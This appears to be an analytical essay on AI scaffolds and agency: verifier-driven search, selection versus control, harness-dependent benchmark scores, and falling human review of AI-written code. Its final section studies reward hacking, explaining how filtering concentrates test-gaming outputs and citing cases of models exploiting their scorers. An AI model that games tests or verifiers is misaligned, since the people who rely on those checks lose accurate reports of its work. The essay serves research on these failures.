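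Novikov and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. They chose problems in which one program can construct an object and another can measure it, so these rates are weak evidence about mathematics in general. Google has also used AlphaEvolve in its data centres, and Novikov and colleagues report that it found a better way to schedule work there. They exclude tasks that need experiments by hand, since no program can score those.

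Writing the evaluation program can take a long time. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that experts worked for many months to discover the constraints and scores that would lead the system to valid solutions. Many details of what they wanted became clear to them only after they saw early results. Editors can also discover what they want while reading drafts, but the AlphaEvolve users had to turn each discovery into code.

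The commercial version of AlphaEvolve also leaves this work to the user. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, users must supply working code and specify how to measure performance, and they cannot start from a description in ordinary language. AlphaEvolve can use a language model to grade qualities that are hard to program, such as simplicity, but the user still chooses which qualities count.

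### Models that write evaluators

Many engineering problems cannot be scored quickly. In *Janus*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note that a computer can check the 48-multiplication method in under a millisecond, whereas simulating one way of controlling traffic on a large computer network takes 11 to 27 hours. Testing a fast-charging method on a physical battery takes about four days. A search can use a faster substitute scorer, at the risk of overoptimisation. In one example, a fixed scorer guided a search for brighter versions of a fluorescent protein. The predicted score rose to about 5.6 while the measured brightness fell to about 2.9.

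In Janus, a language model writes the substitute scorers as short programs, using what it has learned about the subject. The scaffold adjusts their numbers to fit the real results so far, and the model keeps writing new scorers as the search continues. The scaffold rates each scorer mainly by whether its top picks include the best real results. This makes more sense than using average accuracy, because errors among the top picks are the ones that waste real evaluations.

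In Janus, a high predicted score only puts a candidate in a queue, and the candidate must pass the real evaluation before it can become a parent for later programs. On five design tasks, Janus achieved 99% of the improvement of a version without substitute scorers, using 59.1% fewer real evaluations on average. The model had therefore taken over much of the screening, while people still defined the real evaluation.

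Three other systems divide the work differently:

- In *SCOPE* (2026), models write the objectives that guide a search, and the scaffold judges each objective by how well the resulting programs do in a later evaluation.
- *AgenticEvolve* (2026) lets agents design and run experiments of their own between submissions, but keeps the formal evaluation separate.
- *MEMENTO* (2026) goes furthest in handing over the choice of evaluator. A model writes several evaluators for programs that control an agent's behaviour, model judges vote for one, and that evaluator then stays fixed for the rest of the search.

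MEMENTO's judges compare the evaluators on recorded behaviour from the starting program. An evaluator that does well on those recordings may do worse on the very different behaviour a long search produces, as happened with the protein scorer. Janus reduces this risk by checking its scorers against new results throughout the search. It can do this only because someone has defined a real test and pays to run it.

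### Training on the samples that pass

A scaffold normally has to repeat its selection for every new task, but training can make some of the benefit permanent. In *expert iteration*, a model generates many samples for a large set of training problems, a verifier keeps the good ones, and further training makes the model more likely to produce outputs like them. The improved model then generates the next batch. In *distillation of best-of-n*, the scaffold uses a scorer to keep the best of n samples for each prompt, and the model learns to produce such outputs on the first try. Both methods need the verifier or scorer only during training, so the model can later use what it has learned on problems that have no test.

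Suppose a model could learn to imitate the best of eight of its own samples perfectly. One new sample would then be as good, on average, as the best of eight old ones. The best of eight new samples would match the best of 64 old ones, and after six rounds of training a single sample would match the best of 262,144 of the original model's. Real training achieves less, because the model has to generalise from a limited set of problems and learns nothing directly from a problem on which every sample fails.

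Training can also build the verifier's mistakes into the model. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that a model solves a task 10% of the time and the precision ceiling of its tests is 68%. If the model learned to reproduce the accepted programs exactly, a single sample would be correct 68% of the time. But a second round with the same tests would add nothing, because tests that always give the same verdict on the same program would accept everything the model now wrote, including the 32% that was wrong. Further improvement would need better tests.

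AlphaCode 2 suggests how much a better generator can reduce sampling. It matched AlphaCode's results from a million samples with about 100, a 10,000-fold reduction. Choosing ten submissions therefore takes 3.3 bits of selection instead of 16.6, a reduction of 13.3 bits.

We can't attribute all 13.3 bits to selection that training had absorbed. Google DeepMind says it trained AlphaCode 2 on about 30 million human-written programs for roughly 15,000 contest problems, then briefly on a smaller, higher-quality set. It doesn't mention training on programs that an earlier selector had accepted. The much stronger base model and the learned scorer each account for an unknown part of the saving. Even with the saving, Google DeepMind considered the system too expensive to run at scale and still dependent on filtering out obviously bad programs.

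### From o1-ioi's selector to o3's own checks

OpenAI tested more directly whether a model could take over selection by comparing o1-ioi with o3. Engineers had designed almost every step of o1-ioi's selector. For each subtask, the scaffold compared programs on 256 generated inputs, each accepted by at least 75% of the model's checking programs. Once the system solved a subtask, the scaffold used that solution to reject candidates for harder versions of the same subtask.

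OpenAI gave o3 each whole problem in a single prompt, without the hand-built clustering and ranking used for o1-ioi, yet o3 scored 395.64 to o1-ioi's 213. Some selection still happened outside the model. Picking 50 submissions from 1,024 samples takes about 4.4 bits of selection, compared with at least 7.6 for o1-ioi. In simulated Codeforces contests, an earlier version of o3 was rated 2724, compared with 2214 for o1-ioi with its full selector.

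Part of the checking had moved inside each sample, where o3 sometimes compared its fast solution with a slow, simple one. In an example that OpenAI published, the simple solution was a *brute-force* program, which tries every possibility, and o3 ran both programs on random strings of one to four letters. The simple program is easier to get right, so a disagreement usually means that the fast one is wrong. But a misreading of the problem would probably affect both programs in the same way, and tiny inputs don't show whether the fast program is fast enough.

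OpenAI says that nobody designed this strategy for o3. It emerged from reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever led to high scores. People still had a large part in the selection, because they chose the training and how to score the model's outputs.

OpenAI's results support the claim that o3 could reach a gold-medal score without hand-built clustering and ranking. OpenAI went further, concluding that o3's learned strategies had removed the need for them. But o3 also had much more training than o1-ioi and, for the olympiad test, more recent training data. Adding o1-ioi's selector might have raised o3's score further, but OpenAI didn't report a score for that combination. Eight months later, *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* reported a gold-medal result that still relied on clustering and ranking samples, which came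 from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

One clear advantage of checks inside the model is that they can work where the scaffold has no test to run. OpenAI also tried its models on HackerRank Astra, a set of 65 programming projects without public tests. The o1 model, which learned during training to check and correct its work, solved 63.9% on the first try. A filter based on public tests, which supplied most of the gain from o1-ioi's selector on Codeforces, could not have been used there.

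### Human review when output doubles

Someone still has to accept the finished work. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied how this changed at a software company, using data on 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By the end of the study, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

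| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, output per active developer reached 2.09 times its earlier level. AI may not have caused all of the rise. He et al. compared developers with their coworkers in the same months and attributed a factor of about 1.46 to AI use. They treat even that estimate as uncertain because developers chose when and how much to use the tools.

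The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. Together with the shares in the table, these figures suggest that people commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before. But the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. The company had kept up mainly by bypassing human reviewers, and late in the study it began to let an AI review approve some changes automatically. Someone at the company had to decide to allow this, so people still chose what to accept, but for whole classes of changes at once.

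He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell six points. Even a steady merge rate would be weak evidence of quality, because people may have loosened their standard for merging as they read less. Reverts, in which developers undo a merged change, are better evidence, and they made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests by the end. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, once the researchers adjusted for how busy the developers were.

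This is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it doesn't show that the automated reviewers were as good as the people they replaced. A developer reverts a change only after someone notices a problem, and the researchers had no data on security faults, service failures or how hard the new code was to maintain. When METR's maintainers rejected patches that had passed the tests, the reason was often poor code quality, which may never cause a revert. The company may also have used AI for safer changes, which would make AI-written code look better than it was.

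When people did review AI-written changes, they took about 20% longer to get from the first review to a merge than for other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. They also wrote about 9% more comments. The number of revision rounds didn't change, so the extra time probably went more into reading and discussion than into repairs.

Evidence from public projects on whether people still review AI-written code is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people made with AI tools closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public AI projects of 224 organisations, where people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The typical rate for AI-written ones was about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests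 it came from who was submitting the code. The lowest rates, under 30%, were for contributors the paper calls "fleet operators". Even in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, other people had reviewed only about half of that group's work.

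## Does selection done by the scaffold count as the AI system's own agency?

Suppose a coding agent tries ten times to fix a bug, the scaffold submits the patch that passes the most tests, and the patch works. Someone who says that the AI system chose a good patch could be making up to three claims. The first is that the process *optimised*, meaning it produced a better patch than a single attempt usually does. The second is that the process showed *agency*, the capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal. The third is that this agency belongs to "the AI system", which could mean the model, the model together with its scaffold, or even the people who built them both.

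Optimisation is easier to establish than agency or ownership, because anyone can compare the submitted patch with a random one. People who disagree about agency and ownership often have different kinds of optimisation in mind.

### Selection and control

Demski's *Selection vs Control* divides optimisation into two kinds. In *selection*, a process examines many actual candidates, gets feedback on how good each one is, and outputs one of them. A bad candidate wastes only the effort of examining it. In *control*, a process follows a single course and adjusts it along the way. Demski's example is a heat-seeking missile, which can't fly a thousand times and keep the best flight. Each correction affects its only flight and limits what it can do next.

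Selection can be measured more directly than control. We can list the candidates, compare the winner with a random pick and count the bits of selection. A similar figure for control, such as a missile's steering, depends on an assumption about what would otherwise have happened, because we can't observe the flights the missile didn't take.

Many systems combine search and control. A chess program controls a game, since it can't take back a move, but it finds each move by searching through many positions. A clever search also involves some control, because it can try only a limited number of candidates and must choose which to try next.

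| | Majority vote | AlphaCode | Revision loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the scaffold checks | Answers against one another | Programs against example answers, then against one another | One patch against tests, repeatedly |
| Effect of a bad result on the next attempt | None | None | The model sees the error and changes the patch |
| Closest kind | Selection | Selection | Control |

A vote is an unusual form of selection, because an answer's score depends entirely on the other samples. AlphaCode's first step is a plain filter, which Demski calls the most basic kind of selection and a weak one, since it has only one round. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report on an abstract reasoning contest, uses the term "refinement loop" for any process that uses feedback to repeatedly improve a program for one task. The term covers evolutionary searches like AlphaEvolve's, which are closer to repeated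 selection than to control.

A revision loop that runs in a disposable copy of the code still resembles selection in that the agent can undo a bad edit and only the final patch counts. Mistakes last, however, if the same agent sends e-mails or changes a live database.

Demski had doubts about the boundary between selection and control. The essay considers several ways to define it, such as whether feedback is perfect and whether only the end result matters, and gives counterexamples. It ends by suggesting that they may be ways of analysing a system more than kinds of system. The last row of the table is therefore a judgement about which analysis is more useful.

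Flint proposed a definition of an optimising system that covers both kinds. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) reports it as a system that reliably moves towards one of a few target states from many starting points, and recovers if something disturbs it on the way.

If agency means reaching a goal despite disturbances, a revision loop fits well. If someone deletes a line of the patch halfway through a rollout, the next test will fail and the model will probably repair the damage. AlphaCode cannot recover this way once it has chosen its ten programs, so if a fault scrambles one of them, the scaffold submits it anyway. A vote with a large lead can lose a few samples without changing the result, but it selects the model's most common answer, whether or not that answer is right.

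Flint's definition of optimisation applies to the whole system. Kenton and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify which part is the agent and which is the environment. It can therefore establish that optimisation is happening, but not which part of the system is doing it.

### Taking away the person who picks

One argument for crediting the system is that once selection is automated, only the system is left to do any choosing. When Porr generated eight GPT-3 drafts and Fontanella-Khan combined the best parts, critics could say that people had done the choosing. If a program replaced both of them, scoring the drafts and publishing a compilation, the article might come out the same, but no outside party would pick anything during the run.

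The people who wrote the scoring program still did some of the selecting in advance. Even if no outside person did any selecting, that wouldn't be enough to make the system an agent. When a referee tosses a coin to decide which team kicks off, no person decides the result, but nobody thinks the coin does either. Replacing a human selector with a scoring program moves the selection inside the system, but it takes a further argument to show that this selection is agency.

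The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance* could supply that argument. As Kenton and colleagues summarise it, something is an agent if we can usefully understand its behaviour as trying to optimise an objective. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) describes Dennett's two alternatives. The physical stance predicts behaviour from a system's physical properties, and the design stance predicts it from how the system is built.

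The design stance works better for a vote. Anyone who knows the counting rule can tell from the samples which answer the scaffold will submit. Someone who assumes that the system is trying to find the right answer will make worse predictions. In the MATH experiment with 10,000 samples per problem, predictions based on that assumption would have been wrong more than half the time. Similarly, someone who knows how AlphaCode filters and clusters its samples can predict its ten submissions, while someone who assumes that it aims to solve the problem would predict success, which came only about a third of the time.

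Nobody can tell from a coding agent's scaffold code which file the model will open, or what it will do when a package is missing. But someone who knows that the model is trying to fix a bug can predict that it will look for another way to run the test. Knowing the goal helps with prediction because the model reacts to obstacles in many ways that all serve that goal. This supports treating the model and its tools as an agent during a rollout, but it gives much less reason to treat the final pick from ten patches as more than a mechanical step.

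### A goal-seeking loop around a model that wants nothing

A system might have a goal even if its model has none. Veedrac's *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* imagines a powerful model that only predicts text. It has no memory between requests, and nothing in its training rewarded it for gathering resources. Its owner asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When the owner asks for a better way, the model returns a short script. The script prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each one, and runs whatever code comes back.

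Veedrac counts this script as an agent because it has a stated goal and a routine for pursuing it. The model wrote the script because training had made it good at answering questions and a script was a good answer to this one, not because it had a goal of becoming an agent.

In the story, the owner reads the script and doesn't run it. Veedrac then describes what might have happened if the owner had run it. One copy of the model detects that the programs are badly coordinated and writes code to pass information between them. Others add error handling and a database of results. Eventually one branch shuts down the less organised ones. All of this selection happens among the programs around the model, while the model stays the same.

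The short script is the believable part of Veedrac's story, because people now build such loops on purpose, as Sumner did when he ran up to 64 copies of Claude on the Bun port. In the story, the script then grows into a coordinated whole, but this depends on Veedrac's assumption that the model is extremely capable, and a thought experiment can't show how likely such growth is.

But the story does show that a system can pursue a goal even if its model has none. In the script, the goal is a sentence that the program pastes into every prompt. Replacing that sentence would make the system pursue something else without changing the model.

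Real models may not fully fit the premise. Reinforcement learning rewarded o3 for succeeding at tasks, so some of its tendency to pursue a result probably comes from the model rather than from a sentence in the prompt.

### Random programs through the same tests

One argument against crediting AlphaCode with any agency compares its filter to a sieve, which reliably keeps pebbles and lets sand through without having a goal. If someone fed random text into AlphaCode's filter for long enough, a working program would eventually come out. The random generator and filter would together have solved the problem, though neither understands anything. AlphaCode uses the same filter, so on this argument its successes are no better evidence of agency.

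A generator that types at random would need far more samples to find a working program than AlphaCode's model does. Suppose a working solution is 200 characters long and the generator chooses each character at random from the 95 on an English keyboard. The chance of producing one particular solution is 1 in 95^200, which is less than one in 10^395. Even if 10^100 different programs of that length would work, the generator would need more than 10^295 attempts on average. On the problem about prime numbers, AlphaCode's model wrote 29 correct programs in about 2,000, or about one in 69.

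Selection has to supply about 980 bits of information with the random generator, even with that generous allowance for alternative solutions. With AlphaCode's model, it had to supply about six bits on the prime-number problem, so nearly all the narrowing happened in the model before the scaffold ran any tests.

The filter also wouldn't work properly on random text. The example test for the Backspace problem has only four answers, and a 25-character Python program can print them without reading the input. A random generator would produce that program after about 10^49 attempts, long before it produced a real solution. The first program to pass the filter would almost certainly be one that just prints the expected answers, and it would fail the hidden tests. AlphaCode's filter is useful because most of the programs it receives are serious attempts at the problem.

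The calculation shows that the model contributes far more than the filter, but not that the model is an agent. A filter would also need very few tries if its candidates came from a printed book of solutions, and a book isn't an agent. The sieve argument is right that one round of filtering isn't enough for agency, however many candidates go through it.

A selector with no goals can still produce an agent. Demski describes natural selection as a much more powerful process than a sieve, one that works by repeating selection many times. It has produced animals that plainly pursue goals. So we can't infer from a scaffold's mechanical choice among ten rollouts whether the model was acting as an agent within each of them.

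### Goals that came from someone else

Another objection is that the system's goals are not its own. Problem setters wrote AlphaCode's tests, and users write AlphaEvolve's evaluation programs. On this view, the goals belong to those people, much as a letter's purpose belongs to its writer and not to the machine that sorts it.

Human goals also have outside sources. A programmer may fix a bug because a manager assigned it, and want the salary because of needs that evolution supplied, but we still consider the programmer an agent. Veedrac makes the related point that evolution gave people urges that helped spread their genes without giving them the aim of spreading those genes. People who explore space will do so for human reasons, whatever process shaped them.

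So the origin of a goal can't settle whether the selection counts as the system's own agency. What the holder can do when the goal stops making sense matters more. A programmer who discovers that the requested fix would delete customers' data will probably stop and talk to the manager. AlphaCode's filter would keep any program whose outputs matched the examples, whatever else was wrong with it. A coding agent falls in between, because the model can question the request or rewrite a bad test, though it can also rewrite a good test that its patch fails.

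### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

Kenton and colleagues turned a similar idea into a formal test. They define an agent as a system that would change how it chooses actions if those actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that set its price to maximise profit would change the price if it learned that customers had become more price-sensitive.

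Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chose 75% of the time and slips to the other side 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 90%. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of finding the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If the mouse chooses left, the chance is 0.30. Suppose an experimenter changes the probability of the cheese being on the right to 10%, which swaps the two chances. A mouse that learns of the change and starts going left passes the test. A clockwork mouse that always goes right fails it, although both mice had behaved identically until then.

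To apply the test systematically, Kenton and colleagues give each variable in a causal model a *mechanism*, which describes how that variable depends on the others. For example, one mechanism determines how slippery the floor is, and another is the mouse's rule for choosing a direction. Their algorithm changes one mechanism at a time and records which others change as a result.

The mouse's rule for choosing a direction responds to changes in the ice and the cheese, so the algorithm identifies the direction as a decision. The algorithm also cuts causal links to separate goals from means. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would have no reason to respond to the ice. Position is therefore only a means to the goal of getting the cheese.

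Whether a system passes the test depends on whether the process that created it is counted as part of the system. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat will keep working as before and make a cold room colder, so the thermostat on its own fails. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its designers passes. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most policies that reinforcement learning produces. The finished policy generally fails because nothing adjusts it any more, while the training process passes.

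They didn't test sampling scaffolds, but the method extends naturally to them. If a customer began to penalise the most common answer, a majority vote would keep submitting it until an engineer intervened, so the vote passes only if we count the engineer as part of the system. AlphaCode's filter would respond to new example tests, but not to a new rule on the contest's server that the shortest correct program wins.

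A revision loop can adapt to more changes without help. If the editing command started writing to the wrong folder, the tests would keep failing, and a capable model would probably investigate and use a different command. The model's weights are frozen, but its choices depend on the growing record of earlier turns. If we treat the turns as repeated trials, which is how Kenton and colleagues suggest the mouse could learn, the loop passes the agency test for any change it can observe and respond to. This adaptation depends on both the model and the scaffold, because the scaffold keeps the record, and without that record the model could make the same mistake on every turn.

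*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) proposes a related minimum requirement. A system must transform the information it receives irreversibly, and the transformation must be able to adapt over time. A majority vote seems to meet only the first condition. Nobody can reconstruct forty answers from the winner, but the counting rule never changes. Meeting both conditions wouldn't prove that a system was an agent, because the paper presents them as necessary but not sufficient.

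Kenton and colleagues also show that someone who looks only at a system's parts can miss its goal. In a common design for reinforcement learning, an *actor* chooses actions on the advice of a *critic*. The actor aims only to follow that advice, and the critic aims only to predict the reward accurately. An analyst who treated the critic as the only agent would wrongly conclude that the system wasn't trying to influence the reward. A less detailed model that treats the actor and critic as one agent correctly shows that it was.

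When a model proposes patches and a scaffold scores them, the two together push towards patches that pass the tests. An analyst who examines them separately could miss this, because the model only produces text and the scaffold only compares numbers.

### Where the system ends

Both descriptions of the actor and the critic are accurate, although one contains two agents and the other contains one. Abel and colleagues argue that this is true in general, and that any measurement of agency depends on a frame of reference. They start from four conditions that an agent must meet. Each condition requires a choice that the system itself doesn't determine, as a coding agent shows:

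| Condition | What someone must choose | Possible choices for a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| It has a boundary | What counts as inside | The model alone, or also its tools, tests and stored record |
| It is the source of its actions | Which causes to include | Trace a deleted file to the model, or further back to the user's request |
| It has a goal | What makes a goal meaningful | "Fix the bug", or "make the tests pass" |
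| It adapts | Which changes count | Any new edit after an error, or only a change in the rule that produces edits |

The third condition needs such a choice because every system fits some goal. Abel and colleagues give the example of a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees, which we could describe as its goal. Their argument is philosophical. They don't offer a proof or a way to measure agency, and they leave the exact definition of a frame to later work.

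Drawing the boundary is particularly awkward for anyone who wants to count only the model. Abel and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of a learning program whose boundary could include or exclude the random-number generator. Language models raise the same problem, because an ordinary program randomly draws each token. If selection can't be part of the AI system's behaviour because an ordinary program does it, then the draws that produced every word of the answer can't be either. People who count those draws need another reason to exclude the choice among finished samples.

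Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. Some frames predict or explain more than others, and Abel and colleagues suggest that Dennett's stance could become a rule for choosing between frames on those grounds. The choice also depends on its purpose. A company that wants to know how its product will behave should include the scaffold. A developer about to release a model's weights should consider the scaffolds that other people might build around it. For a court deciding who should pay for damage, the relevant system includes the people who set the goal and chose to run the program.

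### Can people inspect agency built from scaffolding?

Whether agency lies in the scaffold or the model could also affect safety. A scaffold is ordinary code, so an engineer can read the goal in the prompt, the tests that a candidate must pass and the turn limit. The engineer can also record every step, remove a tool or change the goal by editing a sentence. Nobody can read or edit a model's billions of weights in this way. It may therefore be safer to put a readable loop around a model with few goals of its own than to train a model to pursue goals over long periods.

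Veedrac's story somewhat supports this. The owner in the story avoided harm because the dangerous part was a script that a person could read and decline to run.

But a readable loop can still have unpredictable results. The paperclip script takes about a minute to read, and it basically says to do whatever the model suggests. Veedrac says the agent part can be "a bunch of janky generated scripts" because the intelligence comes from the model they call. Reading the scripts would usefully reveal the goal and the tools, but not the plans.

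Scaffolds are also easy to replace. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, to clearing every level with a scaffold built by Nvidia. A safety test of a model in a simple scaffold may therefore be a poor guide to the same model's behavior in a better one.

Training can also move a scaffold's work into the model, where it is harder to inspect. OpenAI's engineers could inspect every rule in o1-ioi's selector, but o3 learned its own way of checking programs. A developer who wants to keep the selection process easy to inspect may have to accept lower performance.

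### Who scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3?

A dispute over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows how credit depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. The games in ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. Scores depend on how many actions the player needs compared with people.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two *harnesses*, another word for scaffolds. The Standard harness treats every company's models alike and lets Astra carry forward only the notes that it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, a step called *compaction*. The scores also depend on a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts:

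| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The widely quoted figures, 62.7% and 99.9%, are each the best of six results for one harness. Reporting the best result is a small form of selection, but with the adapter it adds at most 3.2 points. The gap between the harnesses is 35.9 points when both are at maximum effort. The better result also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

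This gap came from managing the model's context, the text and reasoning available to it at each step. The adapter didn't draw extra attempts at a game and filter them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already explained the effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. With retained reasoning and compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while its output fell to about a sixth of what it had been.

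OpenAI credited the model. Its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, says that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3" with a score of 99.9%. TNW replied that an assembled system had achieved the score, whereas OpenAI was selling a model, though TNW acknowledged that any developer can use the same settings. ARC Prize decided to publish results from both the Standard harness and the adapter from then on. It considers the Standard harness the fair way to compare companies, and the adapter a test of what a model can do with the features its own provider designed.

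The model's and the harness's contributions depend on each other, so no single percentage describes either one, and subtracting 62.7 from 99.9 doesn't give the harness's share of the credit. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with much the same settings, though on a different set of games, so the settings don't produce a near-perfect score with every model. Astra didn't reach that score without them either, at least in ARC Prize's tests.

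There is still good reason to give Astra more credit here than a model gets when a filter picks out its one correct answer. The adapter preserved Astra's own reasoning, while AlphaCode's filter used outside information, the right answers to the examples. People who play the games also remember their thoughts from one move to the next, so comparing Astra with them seems fairer when it has the adapter.

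The adapter also weakens the claim that scaffolds are easy to inspect. Astra scored higher with the adapter than in the Standard harness, but ARC Prize couldn't see the reasoning that the adapter carried forward, whereas it could read the notes that Astra kept in the Standard harness.

Selection did play a part in another high score on these games. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Schema, a harness in which a model writes each game's rules as a program, tests that program against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan. The team reported 99% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, which ARC Prize hasn't verified. Opus 4.8 played every game first. If it scored below 80 on a game, Fable 5 played that game too, and the team kept the higher score. The team therefore selected results using the benchmark's own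 score, which a player facing an unfamiliar game wouldn't normally have.

ARC Prize also tried Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it run code. Astra wrote its own tools for each game, including search algorithms and planners. In a maze game with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, added others for combat and moving patrols, and then wrote one to check its predictions against what it observed. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, partly because the human testers had no such tools.

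Like o1-ioi's selector, those search programs ran outside the model's weights, but Astra had written them. Counting only what happens inside the weights as the system's own agency would attribute both searches to the scaffold. That would be a poor basis for predicting what Astra will do when it can run code, because Astra can build part of its scaffold itself.

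## When a filtered system games its verifier, what does that show about the model?

Suppose a coding system draws a thousand patches for a hard bug and submits one that passes the tests. A reviewer then discovers that the patch *games* the tests by exploiting a gap in them instead of fixing the bug. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. The patch isn't enough to conclude that the model tries to fool its tests, because the reviewer has seen only one patch out of a thousand, and filtering can make a very rare kind of output common among those the tests accept.

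### How filtering makes rare gaming common

The table illustrates this with invented numbers. The tests accept every sample that either solves the task honestly or games the tests, and they reject all others.

| | Ordinary task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Samples that are honest and correct | 50% | 0.1% |
| Samples that game the tests | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Samples that the tests accept | 50.1% | 0.2% |
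| Share of accepted samples that game the tests | 0.2% | 50% |
| Chance that 1,000 samples include an accepted one | almost 100% | 86% |

The model games the tests at the same low rate on both tasks. On the hard task, the system will probably still find something to submit, but half of its submissions will have gamed the tests. Someone who read only the submissions might think the model cheats when the work gets difficult, but the only difference is that it succeeds honestly less often.

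On the hard task, successful gaming and honest correct work are equally common before filtering, and they remain equally common afterwards because the filter removes only the other 99.8% of samples, which are honest failures. If h is the share of samples that are honest and correct, and g the share that successfully game the tests, gaming makes up g/(g + h) of the accepted samples. Filtering therefore multiplies the rate of gaming by 1/(g + h), which is about 2 on the ordinary task and 500 on the hard one. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) calls the equivalent of g/(g + h) the hacked share, but counts every wrong answer the verifier accepts, including honest mistakes.

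Filtering can also make gaming look rarer than it is, because it discards failed attempts. Suppose a model tries to game the tests in 10% of its samples but only one attempt in five works, while half of its honest samples pass. Gaming then makes up only about 4% of the accepted samples. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that shortcuts clearly raised models' win rates in some test environments and hardly at all in others. In METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), inspecting suspiciously high scores on some research tasks turned up a few cases of gaming, but reading every run on those tasks turned up far more, because many attempts had failed.

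A selector that ranks samples by score can directly favour those that game the score, as Sakana's search for the fastest kernel did. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a similar problem in models that turn images and instructions into robot movements. As the number of candidates grew, selection increasingly favoured movements whose verifier scores were too high. With 75 candidates and one kind of verifier error, always choosing the top-scoring candidate led to safety violations in 9.8% of cases. Choosing at random, with better odds for higher-scoring candidates, reduced this to 8.2%.

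### A prediction that doesn't require a goal

Alignment theorists, who study how AI systems might fail to do what people intend, have long predicted that strongly optimising a proxy will exploit its flaws. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces the general warning about badly chosen objectives to a 2003 work by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Researchers have measured the predicted effect in the overoptimisation of reward models. The prediction is about the whole optimising process, so a filtered system can confirm it even if the model has no goal of its own.

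*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) cites a 1998 paper in which an evolutionary search for ways to land aircraft got a perfect score by exploiting an error in its physics simulator. The search only varied candidates and kept the ones that scored well, so it exploited the error without any intent to fool the simulator.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, argues that keeping high-scoring outputs can be enough to concentrate them on a scorer's weakness, even if nothing in the system represents that weakness. The paper is a theoretical framework with no new experiments on language models. Wahi also points out that a flawed score doesn't always lead to gaming. If a scorer rates every output ten points too high, the best output still comes first. The flaw matters only when it changes the order of outputs that the system can produce.

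Filtering explains how often gaming appears among the submissions, but not the content of a gaming sample, which the model wrote. A program that passes a weak test but fails to handle an unusual case may be an ordinary mistake. But if the model's reasoning sets out a plan to get past the test, the model can evidently produce such plans, even if it does so once in a thousand tries. One such sample is still weak evidence about what the model usually does, because the scaffold would have selected it however rare it was.

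### Gaming in a single attempt

Alternatively, the model itself may have learned to game tests. Developers now train many models by *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, which rewards outputs that an automatic check accepts. If gaming the check earned rewards during training, the model may do it on its first attempt, even without a scaffold that filters its outputs.

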